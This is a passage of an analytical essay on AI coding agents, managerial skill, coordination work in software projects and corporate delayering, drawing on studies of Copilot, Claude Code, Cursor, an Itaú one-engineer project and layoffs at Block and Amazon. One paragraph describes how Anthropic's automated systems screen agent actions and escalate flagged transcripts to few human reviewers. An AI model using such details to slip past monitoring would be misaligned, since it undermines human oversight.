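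The first premise is false for autocomplete but broadly true for agents, since Claude Code's users make most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions. In Feng and colleagues' interviews and tasks with 20 engineers, seniors doing unfamiliar work used agents selectively, for ideas or low-level tasks, while juniors often relied on them too much and struggled to correct their mistakes. On familiar work, both groups kept control by giving small, focused instructions. Since the juniors could delegate well when they understood the task, they may have lacked technical knowledge on unfamiliar work rather than skill at delegating. Company policies also determined much of what engineers could hand over, whatever their skill.

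### Leading people and leading agents

Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested the second premise in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*. In their study, 249 people each led six teams of three people and six teams of three AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half led the human teams first and the rest led the AI teams first, so that practice would not favour either kind of team.

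The teams solved puzzles such as identifying a strange fish's species and the virus it had. Each member received eight clues, four shared with the whole team and four known only to that member. Some clues ruled out an answer and others were irrelevant. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to draw out their clues, combine them and manage the time. The leader then divided 100 points among five possible answers according to how likely each seemed.

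The researchers assigned people to teams at random, so if a leader's teams kept beating expectations, the leader was probably the reason. To separate leadership from puzzle skill, they adjusted for each leader's results on solo puzzles, a reasoning test and a typing test.

Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%. Leaders' scores with agents correlated with their scores with people at 0.81, or 0.69 after adjusting for individual skills (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.81). Both correlations are corrected for noise in the scores. Without that correction, they are 0.67 and 0.52.

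Weidmann and colleagues also looked at how the better leaders behaved. Each figure in the table is the difference in leadership score, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the behaviour.

| Leader's behaviour | With people | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing more words | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Asking more questions | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Taking more turns in conversation | 0.20 | 0.18 |
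| Saying "we" and "us" more | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Expressing more positive emotion | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Good leaders of both kinds of team asked more questions and had more back-and-forth, but they did not write significantly more. Positive emotion had the strongest link with success in leading people, but its link with success in leading agents was weaker and not significant at the 0.05 level. Together, the five behaviours account for only 14% of the variation in success between leaders of people and 8% between leaders of agents.

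This is good evidence that some skill carries over from people to agents, but the puzzles tested only part of a manager's job. Leaders had to gather scattered information and reach a decision. They didn't choose the goal, divide up a project or judge finished work. A developer directing a coding agent also often has to give it knowledge it lacks, rather than gather knowledge from it. The agents had much the same instructions as the human followers because the researchers wanted to know whether agents could replace people in a cheaper leadership test. The researchers haven't yet checked whether scores on that test predict success at leading in a real workplace.

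### Managers who use Claude Code

Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code in actual work. Among the ten largest occupational groups, people in management had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, slightly above the 34% for software staff. Management was also one of the fastest-growing occupations outside software among the tool's users.

The researchers suggest that skill at managing may transfer to directing an agent. Another explanation they give is that managers may be more likely to tell Claude that it has done what they asked. Because a user's confirmation counts as evidence of success, this would give managers more verified successes without better results.

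Some of these managers may also be programmers. Claude inferred each user's occupation from clues such as file names and project documents, then matched it to the US government's list of occupations, which puts managers of computer systems under management. An engineering manager with twenty years of coding experience could therefore raise the managers' average. The result shows that managers who choose to use Claude Code do about as well with it as developers, but it doesn't show that managing taught them how. A better test would compare managers with non-managers who know as much about the task.

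### AI that works and AI that advises

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give a theoretical reason to expect that people who direct agents will gain most. They start from Garicano's model, in which workers pass problems they cannot solve to someone more knowledgeable, and add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. They distinguish autonomous AI, which can do a job or give advice, from non-autonomous AI, which can only give advice. Their example of non-autonomous AI is GitHub Copilot suggesting code.

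In the model, a person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone. Someone who helps others is a "solver". As in Garicano's original model, a solver's span of control, the number of workers they can help, depends on how often workers need help and how long each question takes.

Suppose each question takes half of a solver's available time, and each agent has one problem and an even chance of solving it alone. Each agent then takes up a quarter of the solver's time on average, so she can support four. If she can solve 90% of problems, she and her four agents will solve 3.6 on average. Renting an agent costs as much as it would produce alone, or 0.5, so the four cost 2. That leaves her with 1.6, compared with 0.9 if she worked by herself.

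A colleague who can solve 80% of problems keeps 1.2 under the same arrangement, compared with 0.8 alone. The two people differ by 0.1 in knowledge but by 0.4 in earnings, because each applies their knowledge to four agents' problems. AI that can do the work therefore favours the most knowledgeable people. Someone who knows exactly as much as the agents always loses, because a firm can rent an agent instead.

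AI that only advises has the opposite effect. In the model it has no other use, so its advice costs nothing when computing power is plentiful. A person who can solve almost no problems alone can now solve half of them, and keeps the whole gain. The expert benefits less than she would from AI that can do the work itself, because AI that only advises does no routine work for her and may compete with her as an adviser.

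The two kinds of AI also change who directs whom.

| Type of AI | What people do, compared with before AI |
|---|---|
| Does the work and knows as much as a typical worker | The top experts direct agents, and some former workers become solvers. People who remain workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers. |
| Does the work and knows as much as a typical solver | Agents help the least knowledgeable people, and some former solvers return to routine work. The remaining solvers support more workers each. |
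| Only advises | The least knowledgeable people take their questions to AI, while others still take theirs to people. |

Ide and Talamàs's model implies that if AI agents progress from a worker's knowledge to a solver's, the number of people in solving roles will first rise above its old level and then fall below it. The most knowledgeable people gain at both stages, as long as answering a question doesn't take too long, but they lose if AI can solve every problem.

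The model is about earnings, so its predictions concern absolute gains more than percentage gains. In that respect, it fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that interactive agents added the most commits for developers who were already the most active.

However, the valuable skill in this model is knowing the answer. A solver doesn't have to delegate well or set priorities, and a manager who knows less about the work than the agents do can't help them. The model supports the case for experienced developers at least as well as it supports the case for managers.

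Managerial skill matters more when an expert must also check for mistakes that agents miss. Ide and Talamàs assume that workers ask for help only with problems they cannot solve, but a coding agent may return faulty work without detecting the error. If the expert in the example had to spend as long checking every problem as she now spends on each question, she could support only two agents. She would keep 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is less than the 0.9 she would earn alone. She would then gain from directing agents only if she could quickly tell which work needed her attention, as a good manager can.

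### The parts of managing that agents don't need

People who direct AI agents don't have to hire, motivate or promote them. Ozar complains that these people inherit workers they did not choose and cannot reward or really threaten to fire. He means to describe a bad management job, but his description also shows that directing AI leaves out much of what managers do. AI may therefore make specifying and checking work more valuable while adding little to the value of skills that managers use only with people.

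The same gap means that someone can lead agents well and staff badly. If scores for leading agents and for leading people both follow a bell curve, the adjusted correlation of 0.69 implies that about one in seven of those in the top quarter with agents are below average with people. Those scores come from a puzzle lasting minutes, and nobody had to work with the leader afterwards. A developer might write excellent instructions for an agent and give a junior colleague equally exact orders, leaving the colleague no room to learn. A company that promoted her for her results with agents would know little about how she treats people.

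The third premise is that people with managerial skill gain more from AI, and neither study shows this. Weidmann and colleagues measured how well people led agents, but not how much the agents improved their results. The Claude Code study has the same limitation. Good managers may get good results with agents because they would have got good results without them.

Even if all three premises hold, managers may not benefit as a group. Suppose a company has eight developers and a manager, and agents let three of the developers do all the work. Each of the three now spends most of the day delegating to agents and checking their work, so the company uses more managerial skill than before. But it may have the three report directly to the head of engineering and eliminate the manager's job.

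The company may also already employ people with the skill. In the leadership experiment, age, gender, ethnicity and education did not predict who led well, and Weidmann and colleagues conclude that employers overlook many potential leaders. If plenty of developers can already direct agents well, demand for the skill could grow a lot without raising current managers' pay.

### When agents start to plan

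The argument also assumes that people will keep setting the direction while agents carry it out. Anthropic's figures on its own work show how quickly that division can shift, though an AI company is not a typical employer. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). By September the share was over 90%, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

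An engineer could still plan and check all the code that Claude writes, so those figures alone don't threaten the case for managerial skill. The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, put this share at 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. "Leading" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured, but it at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

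The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the share Claude led had been below 1% in February. For the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records in July. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were. Because Anthropic's own product assessed how much of the company's work it was doing, the exact percentage deserves some caution.

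In an outside review, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, which makes their conclusion hard for others to check. The estimate also concerns "well specified tasks", which someone still has to specify.

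Claude seems to be getting better at planning too. Anthropic's researchers looked at difficult points in real research sessions and tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the person had. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which draws on Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*. Choosing the next step is a planning decision, though a much smaller one than choosing what to research.

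Software is also taking over some of the supervision. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, KSL reports, far too many for people to watch individually. One automatic system screens every action before an agent carries it out. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those go to a person, according to IT之家. These systems look for dangerous behaviour rather than poor research, but automatic quality review could reduce the need for human checking in the same way.

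Defenders of the case reply that people will remain responsible for goals however well agents plan. State of AI notes that Anthropic's June essay names choosing goals as Claude's main gap. Both junior and senior engineers in Feng and colleagues' study still considered themselves responsible for code that AI had helped write. Ide and Talamàs's model also leaves goals outside the agents' work, because it assumes a supply of jobs without explaining where they come from. If the invoicing company exports one customer's data to another, the customers will want an answer from a person who can change how the company works.

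This reply is convincing about who must answer for the work, but it doesn't establish how valuable skill at directing agents will be. A few executives could take responsibility for goals that thousands of agents pursue, which would make their judgement very valuable without helping the middle managers below them. A company could also keep a manager in charge of a project for legal reasons after an agent had become better at planning it, in which case her planning skill would add little to the result.

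## What happens to coordination work in software projects and firms

The case for fewer managers depends on AI removing coordination work, but AI may only move it from one task to another. In the invoicing example, suppose a junior developer stops asking her senior colleague how refunds work, which saves him two hours a week. With an agent, she also opens three pull requests a week instead of one. If he needs an hour to review each one, the two extra reviews use up the two hours he saved.

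Whether such exchanges are typical depends on the kind of coordination. Coordination includes asking for help, dividing work, reviewing it and agreeing on what to do next, and AI does not affect all of these in the same way.

### From code to release

Demirer and colleagues found that the gains from AI shrink as code moves towards release. With all three kinds of tool, commits rise by about 180%, but the number of projects a developer works on rises by only 50% and releases by 30%. The table gives the effect of each tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

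| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | No estimate |

The combined figures match the sums of the rows (for commits, 36 + 109 + 34 = 179). These figures don't track one group of developers going from no AI to all three tools, because the autocomplete users adopted in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The 30% for releases includes only two tools, since autonomous agents can't release software themselves.

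Part of the decline along the chain may come from how output is counted. Agents tend to write verbose code, which inflates line counts. The release figures cover only developers who had already released something in the weeks before adoption, so they exclude anyone who finished a first program thanks to an agent. That leaves about 2,800 Claude Code users, compared with 17,346 for commits. A release also has no fixed size, so a team that still ships once a month may put more into each version.

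These problems don't explain the whole decline, because it also appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. The gain in releases also varies by tool. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, but users of Copilot's interactive agent and of Codex made hardly any more than before.

### Why human steps set the limit

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. When the elasticity is high, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate a fairly low elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, so twice as much code is of limited use if people can't review and test more than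 before.

If people's effort at the next stage stays the same, the model's formula with the estimated values is:

growth at the next stage = (0.75 ÷ A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which output grew at the previous stage, so A = 2 means that output doubled. The 0.75 reflects how heavily each stage depends on the previous one, and the power of three follows from the elasticity of 0.25. Doubling the output of one stage raises the output of the next by about 43%. The next stage can't grow by more than 59%, however large A becomes.

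Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Applying the formula once for each later stage gives rises of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36% measured), 19% for pull requests (11% measured), 13% for projects (14% measured) and 9% for releases (10% measured).

The formula fits well, but the researchers chose two numbers to match five results, all from the autocomplete data. They also held human effort fixed at every stage, although a developer who saves three hours of writing can use them for review. Interactive agents increased the number of files, commits and pull requests far more than the formula predicts, probably because agents help with those stages directly. The 0.25 is therefore better evidence that human steps limit output than of how much they limit it.

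Not all of those human steps are coordination, because a developer who works alone still has to test her program and decide when it is ready. Studies of teams give a better idea of how much of the remaining work involves other people.

### Reviewing and merging

Copilot increased the amount of code added to open-source projects but made each contribution slower to merge. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (Song, Agarwal and Wen, 2024) studied 7,637 active projects from January 2021 to December 2022, using data from GitHub on the share of each project's developers who used Copilot each month. It compared 4,491 projects that adopted Copilot with 3,146 whose developers used code editors that didn't support it.

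Merged pull requests rose by 5.9% in the projects that used Copilot. More people contributed, and each contributed slightly more. But pull requests took 8% longer to merge on average, and each merged pull request received 6.5% more comments. Since there were also more pull requests, the total amount of discussion must have grown by roughly 13%, about twice the growth in merged pull requests.

Song and colleagues found that more core developers took part in reviewing and that each completed more reviews, the opposite of what we would expect if the delay came from core developers being too busy writing code to review other people's. The time from first review to acceptance also rose, so the delay didn't come only from pull requests waiting for a first review.

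The projects still benefited overall. The number of pull requests merged within three days rose by 4.1%, and reported bugs per merged pull request didn't change significantly. The longer merge time also measures delay rather than labour, because a pull request that waits over a weekend takes two more days to merge without adding to anyone's work.

Discussion increased most for code from peripheral developers, who know the project less well. Copilot helped newcomers take part, but it also raised core developers' share of merged pull requests by about five percentage points, from an average of 83%.

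*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger negative effect on core developers. GitHub's preview of Copilot in June 2021 officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C++, for a year before and after the preview. They also followed 1,699 individual contributors.

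Xu and colleagues define core developers as the quarter who had made the most commits before the preview. Afterwards, these developers reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits. The least active contributors made 43.5% more commits. Contributors also had to revise their pull requests slightly more, adding 2.4% more commits after submitting them.

The 19% fall is doubtful as an estimate of Copilot's effect. People who were unusually active one year tend to be less active the next, with or without AI. The researchers' equation includes a separate change over time for core developers only where Copilot was available, so the estimate may include some of this ordinary decline. The same problem could exaggerate the rise among the least active developers.

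Extra reviewing also seems too small to explain the 19% fall in core developers' commits. If each review took as long as before, they would already have had to spend about three times as long reviewing as coding for 6.5% more reviews to take up the time of the missing commits. Longer reviews could explain more of the fall, but the researchers counted reviews without timing them.

Song and colleagues found that core developers' own merged contributions rose. Their result on output is more convincing than Xu and colleagues' because Song's team knew which projects used Copilot, while Xu's team could only infer it from the programming language. The two studies agree that core developers did more reviewing.

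That seems to contradict Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that maintainers with free Copilot reviewed less. But those maintainers could move to smaller projects, while Song and colleagues followed projects rather than individual maintainers, and someone still had to merge the code in those projects.

### Maintaining what AI has written

Some of the problems caused by faster coding may appear only after the code has been merged. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They identified these projects by their Cursor configuration files and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it.

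In the first month, the projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period after adoption, lines added were 29% higher on average, while the number of commits did not change significantly. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 41%, and neither returned to its earlier level.

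He and his colleagues also estimated how each month's code affected the next month's work. Projects that accumulated more warnings and complexity went on to add code more slowly, which suggests that the early speed helped cause the later slowdown. In the invoicing company, an agent might write its own date-handling code for the export instead of using the program's existing function. The export works, but the next person to change the date format has to find both versions or ask someone who knows about them.

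The gain may also have faded because people stopped using Cursor. A configuration file shows that someone tried the tool, but not that the team kept using it. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many hardly had a team. The study is therefore better evidence about the condition of the code than about how people coordinated.

The short-lived gain contrasts with the lasting rise in commits that Demirer and colleagues found among users of newer agents. Better models may explain part of the difference. The unit of study may also explain part, because a developer can keep up her number of commits by moving to a new project and leaving the complicated code for others to maintain.

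Survey evidence also suggests that AI shifts work to later stages. DORA, a Google research programme, studies how quickly and reliably teams deliver software. Its *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) draws on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals. AI use had previously been associated with slower delivery, but according to TechTarget, this was no longer true in the 2025 report. AI use was still associated with less stable software, which Google Cloud (2025) attributes to faster coding exposing weaknesses in later steps such as testing.

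These correlations are self-reported, and they may exist because teams that already shipped carelessly adopted AI more eagerly. If AI does cause the instability, it also creates coordination work. When a release breaks an invoice export, for example, someone has to find the change that caused it, decide whether to withdraw it, and tell the people who deal with customers.

### Asking for help and holding meetings

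Of all coordination work, AI most plausibly reduces questions to colleagues. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, interviewed 11 developers and managers at the bank BNY Mellon about Copilot. Several said they felt more self-sufficient, and one described previously "poking people individually" for answers. The interviews don't show how many fewer questions people asked. In a separate survey of the bank's developers, 86% were satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week, so any time saved through fewer interruptions was probably modest for most.

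An experiment measured email, meetings and documents directly, though not among developers in particular. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can summarise email, draft replies and documents, and take notes in video meetings. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot.

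Before the experiment, workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to the tool cut this by 1.3 hours on average, and using the tool in at least half of the weeks cut it by an estimated 3.6 hours, or 31%. Workers replied to about as many email conversations as before, but spent less time on each.

Meetings didn't get shorter or rarer, although people used the tool in meetings more than anywhere else. Regular users spent an estimated 0.19 more hours a week in meetings (standard error 0.11), so a drop of more than a couple of minutes a week is unlikely.

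Dillon and colleagues suggest that people changed what they could change on their own. A worker can decide how to read her own email, but she needs her colleagues' agreement to shorten a weekly meeting. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, a companion report by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), offers a second explanation. If AI notes make meetings more useful, people may fill the time they save by moving more work, such as brainstorming, into meetings.

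The results for documents were weaker. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, or roughly three days out of twelve. They didn't finish documents they wrote alone significantly faster, and they didn't complete more documents overall. Shared documents need more back-and-forth, so AI may have helped people keep up with each other's edits, but fewer than 2,000 of the workers contributed to the result for shared documents.

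For the median worker, only about 12% of their closest colleagues had the tool. In the half of the sample with more colleagues who had it, the average share was 37%, and meetings didn't change for them either. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a whole team reorganises around AI, and it didn't test agents that complete tasks on their own. But it shows that a tool can save people a lot of time on communication without making them meet less.

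### A one-person team at a bank

The surest way to reduce coordination within a team is to make the team smaller. A team of n people has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who may need to talk, which makes 28 pairs for eight people, six for four and none for one. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco had planned for four engineers but gave to one engineer and several AI agents.

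The project was a system that lets people without an account at the bank sign documents digitally. It had to work with the bank's older systems and comply with financial regulation. The engineer had more than eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's technology and business. The bank had planned six three-week sprints (fixed periods of work). The engineer finished all five features in three sprints during August and September 2025.

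One agent turned the product's aims into requirements. Another read all nine of the project's repositories and drafted detailed specifications. A third wrote the code for the bank's business rules while the engineer checked each piece, and a fourth worked unsupervised on routine code, such as connections to other systems. All code had to pass automatic tests and security scans before it could move forward.

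Much of the coordination between specialists disappeared. In an ordinary team at the bank, a feature waits for planning meetings, an architecture review, a security check and approval from testers. Agents covered most of these specialties, so the engineer could settle questions in minutes instead of days. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute most of the time saved to this reduced coordination rather than to faster coding.

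The engineer still had to coordinate with people outside the team. An accessibility specialist had to approve each feature, and another person tested the finished system before the bank would deploy it. The engineer's managers still reviewed progress after each sprint. The most common cause of rework was undocumented behavior in older systems, which led the agents to write code that broke rules an experienced colleague might have known.

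Between the first sprint and the third, the engineer's measured output per hour rose more than fivefold. Some of that increase came from the scoring system, which gave little credit for the setup work in the first sprint. But each piece of work still took 15 to 20 days to get through the whole process, which Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute to approvals, testing periods and handovers.

The project took nine engineer-weeks instead of the planned 72, and the bank's direct staffing cost fell from 492,000 reais to 60,000. These results are impressive but hard to interpret. The engineer who did the work also collected the data, and there was no four-person team using the same agents for comparison. The original plan may also have overestimated the work. The paper's productivity figures are inconsistent too. It reports a fall from 8.93 hours per unit of work to 2.2 as a 51% reduction, when it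 is about 75%, and elsewhere gives 0.46 hours per unit.

The researchers don't recommend one-person teams as a general model. If the engineer had fallen ill, nobody else would have understood the system. They propose two engineers who check each other's work, plus a product strategist shared between several such pairs, but they haven't tested this.

### Dividing work between smaller teams

In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer also suggests that firms use smaller teams and put more effort into merging, releasing and maintaining software. Firms could retrain people for those tasks, or keep everyone as developers and run more teams.

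Splitting the same developers into more teams reduces coordination within teams but can increase it between them. If a company has 24 developers in three teams of eight, there are 84 pairs of teammates and three pairs of teams. If it reorganises them into 12 teams of two, there are 12 pairs of teammates and 66 pairs of teams. Work that teammates once settled among themselves may now need someone with authority over both teams, which is a common reason for having managers.

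How much coordination those 66 pairs need depends on the software. If the invoice export and the payment system share code, a change to one can break the other, so the two teams have to plan together. If each part has a stable connection to the rest, the teams can mostly work separately. Google Cloud reports that in DORA's survey, teams with loosely connected systems and quick feedback gained from AI, while those with tightly connected systems and slow processes gained little or nothing. A company may therefore have to reorganise its software before small teams with agents can save it much coordination.

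### Agreeing on priorities

AI has done least to reduce the work of agreeing on what to build, though the evidence is mostly indirect. At Itaú, an agent helped write requirements, but the bank had already decided that it wanted the signature system and how many features to include. Vilas Boas and colleagues say having more people is still valuable when a product's direction is uncertain and competing ideas need debate. Much of that debate happens in meetings, which took as long as before in the experiment at 66 firms.

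Faster coding could even add to coordination work. A team that can build ten features this quarter instead of four has more proposals to compare, and more colleagues from sales and support who expect theirs to be among the ten. But faster coding can also let the team settle some arguments by testing. Instead of debating two designs for the invoice export, the team can build both and see which one customers use.

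App stores provide a rough test of whether people are using the extra capacity well. Demirer and colleagues found that about 100,000 new apps a month were appearing on Apple's App Store by April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before early 2025. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a measure of how much people use them, didn't rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

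The new apps may be poor, or people may not have the time to discover them. The figures do show that being able to build more software doesn't guarantee building something people want. But many of the apps probably come from individuals rather than firms, so the figures don't show that companies are choosing badly what to build.

### Whether AI can do the reviewing

If AI can write code, it may also be able to review it. The limit that Demirer and colleagues describe would then move to a later stage or disappear. In their model, a gain later in the chain passes through fewer human steps, so more of it reaches releases. By the formula above, doubling lines of code raises releases by only about 8%, while doubling pull requests raises them by about 25%. If AI output at a stage needed no human check, people would no longer limit that stage.

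The limit has already moved once, because agents help with pull requests as well as writing code. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI takes on later steps. The link DORA found between AI use and slower delivery also disappeared quickly, by 2025. The data from Song and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues end in 2022, so they show how much review people had to do before capable AI reviewers existed.

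Itaú's project shows that automatic checking can already replace some coordination work. Agents wrote most of the tests from the specifications, and the bank's systems blocked any feature that failed a test. After validation, people found only one defect, an accessibility fault in a sprint that had human approvals but no automatic accessibility checks, which might have caught it.

However, none of these studies compared projects that let AI approve code with projects that kept human reviewers. The rise in pull requests from autonomous agents is weak evidence that review is getting easier, because Demirer and colleagues counted pull requests when an agent opened them, whether or not anyone merged them. Unreviewed pull requests add to reviewers' work. In DORA's 2025 survey, 30% of respondents said they had little or no trust in AI-written code (Google, *2025 state of ai assisted software development*).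 People who distrust the code are unlikely to accept another AI's approval of it, especially if both systems might make the same mistake.

Reviewing also involves settling conflicts between teams, as well as finding faults. An AI reviewer could check that the invoice export uses the right date format and keeps customers' data separate, and could point out that another team is building a similar export. But someone would still have to decide which team should stop, and that team may want to argue.

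## Whether companies are cutting managers and junior staff, and whether AI is the cause

Data on team sizes can show whether companies are delayering (removing levels of management), but not why. A company that removes managers ends up with fewer managers and larger teams whether it did so because AI does their coordination work or because it wanted to save money.

### Counting managers

Managers in the United States had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024, according to Harter's *Span of Control*, an article for the polling company Gallup. With the same number of staff, that would mean about 10% fewer managers. But the median manager still had five or six reports. Harter attributes much of the rise to teams of 25 or more, whose share of all teams grew by two percentage points. For that growth to explain the whole rise, each additional large team would need about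 60 more people than the team it replaced (0.02 × 60 = 1.2). So some of the rise probably came from elsewhere, such as growth in teams that were already large.

Gallup's data cover every industry, and supervising 40 warehouse workers is very different from managing a software team. In May 2025, however, middle managers still made up a growing share of the American workforce, according to *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025). Both findings could be true, because many people with "manager" in their job title, such as product managers, have no direct reports.

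Job adverts show a steeper fall. American employers advertised 42% fewer middle-management jobs at the end of 2024 than at the start of 2022, according to Firstup's *Vanishing Middle Management & the Communication Gaps They Leave Behind*. However, early 2022 was the height of a hiring boom. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which American job openings of all kinds fell by more than 30% after November 2022. Much of the drop in management adverts therefore probably reflects weaker hiring in general. Adverts also miss managers whom companies promote from within.

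The most quoted figure comes from a Korn Ferry survey, in which about 41% of workers said their organisation had trimmed its management layers. The consulting firm surveyed 15,000 workers in ten countries, CFO Dive reports. Fortune published the result in April 2025 (Lazarus, 2025, *Executives are drowning. Blame the vanishing middle management layer*), so the figure mostly reflects decisions that companies made before coding agents spread. Korn Ferry linked the cuts to labour costs, according to Hunt Scanlon's *Power Shift*.

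The 41% is also a share of employees, not of companies or managers. Suppose one company with 41,000 staff removes a management layer, while 59 companies with 1,000 staff each remove none. Then 41% of employees would report fewer layers, although fewer than 2% of companies had cut any. The survey doesn't show how many managers lost their jobs, either.

### Block, Amazon, Meta and Bayer

Block made the most explicit claim that AI allowed it to cut staff. In February 2026 it announced it would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000, Fortune (2026) reported. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, who wants to do without middle managers, credited the company's AI tools, combined with smaller and flatter teams.

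Overhiring is an obvious rival explanation. Block had 13,000 employees by late 2023, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which cites Business Insider. Dorsey told staff at the time that the company's growth had "far outpaced the growth of our business and revenue" (Fortune, 2024). Block cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025.

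Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial officer, told Fortune (2026) that she didn't think the 2026 cut was "about bloat". Gross profit per employee had risen from about $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025, and Block's targets implied about $2 million in 2026. Most of that last increase would come from having fewer employees. If gross profit grows by 20% while 40% of the staff leave, gross profit per employee doubles (1.2 ÷ 0.6 = 2), whatever the reason for the cuts.

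Block's business has held up since. Its gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 22% higher than a year earlier, and Dorsey said in August that AI was helping it release products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Block can apparently run with far fewer people, at least for several months, but that would also be true if it had simply employed too many before.

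By November 2026 Block had not reversed its job cuts. It had rehired about four people in March, one of whom said that managers blamed the layoff on a clerical error, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). On 4 November it told more staff in customer operations, risk operations and learning that it was cutting their jobs, although Dorsey had argued in February for a single large cut because repeated rounds destroy trust. Baller Alert reports that the notice mentioned better tools for routine tasks but did not name AI. None of these accounts gives the number of managers among those who left, so Block's experience is weak evidence that AI can replace managers in particular.

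Amazon has given several reasons for its cuts. In a public memo in September 2024, chief executive Andy Jassy asked each part of the company to raise the ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025, mainly to speed up decisions. After Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, Jassy told investors the reason was culture, not money or AI. In January 2026 Amazon cut 16,000 more jobs, which its chief financial officer attributed to reducing costs as AI spending rose, according to DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring*.

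Meta and the German drug and farming company Bayer began removing layers of management before coding agents existed. In March 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would cut about 10,000 jobs, remove several management layers and ask many managers to become individual contributors. He argued that flatter organisations work faster and that Meta had to adapt to a harsher economy. Bayer announced its own programme in January 2024, hoping to reduce bureaucracy and save €2 billion a year by 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that by June 2026 people were discussing AI as a possible cause of newer restructurings at Meta, Citigroup and other companies.

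### How much of this AI explains

AI agents did not start the removal of management layers, because they began to spread only in early 2025. Middle managers already accounted for a third of all layoffs in 2023, according to an analysis cited in CNBC's *Middle managers are getting laid off*. Companies had other reasons to cut jobs. Many had hired heavily during the pandemic, and borrowing became more expensive as American interest rates rose from March 2022. AI may still have made later cuts deeper or easier to sustain.

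Executives' statements about AI are unreliable evidence because investors may reward them for mentioning it. Block's shares rose more than 20% in early trading after it announced layoffs (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes the suspicion that companies use AI to make ordinary cost-cutting seem forward-looking.

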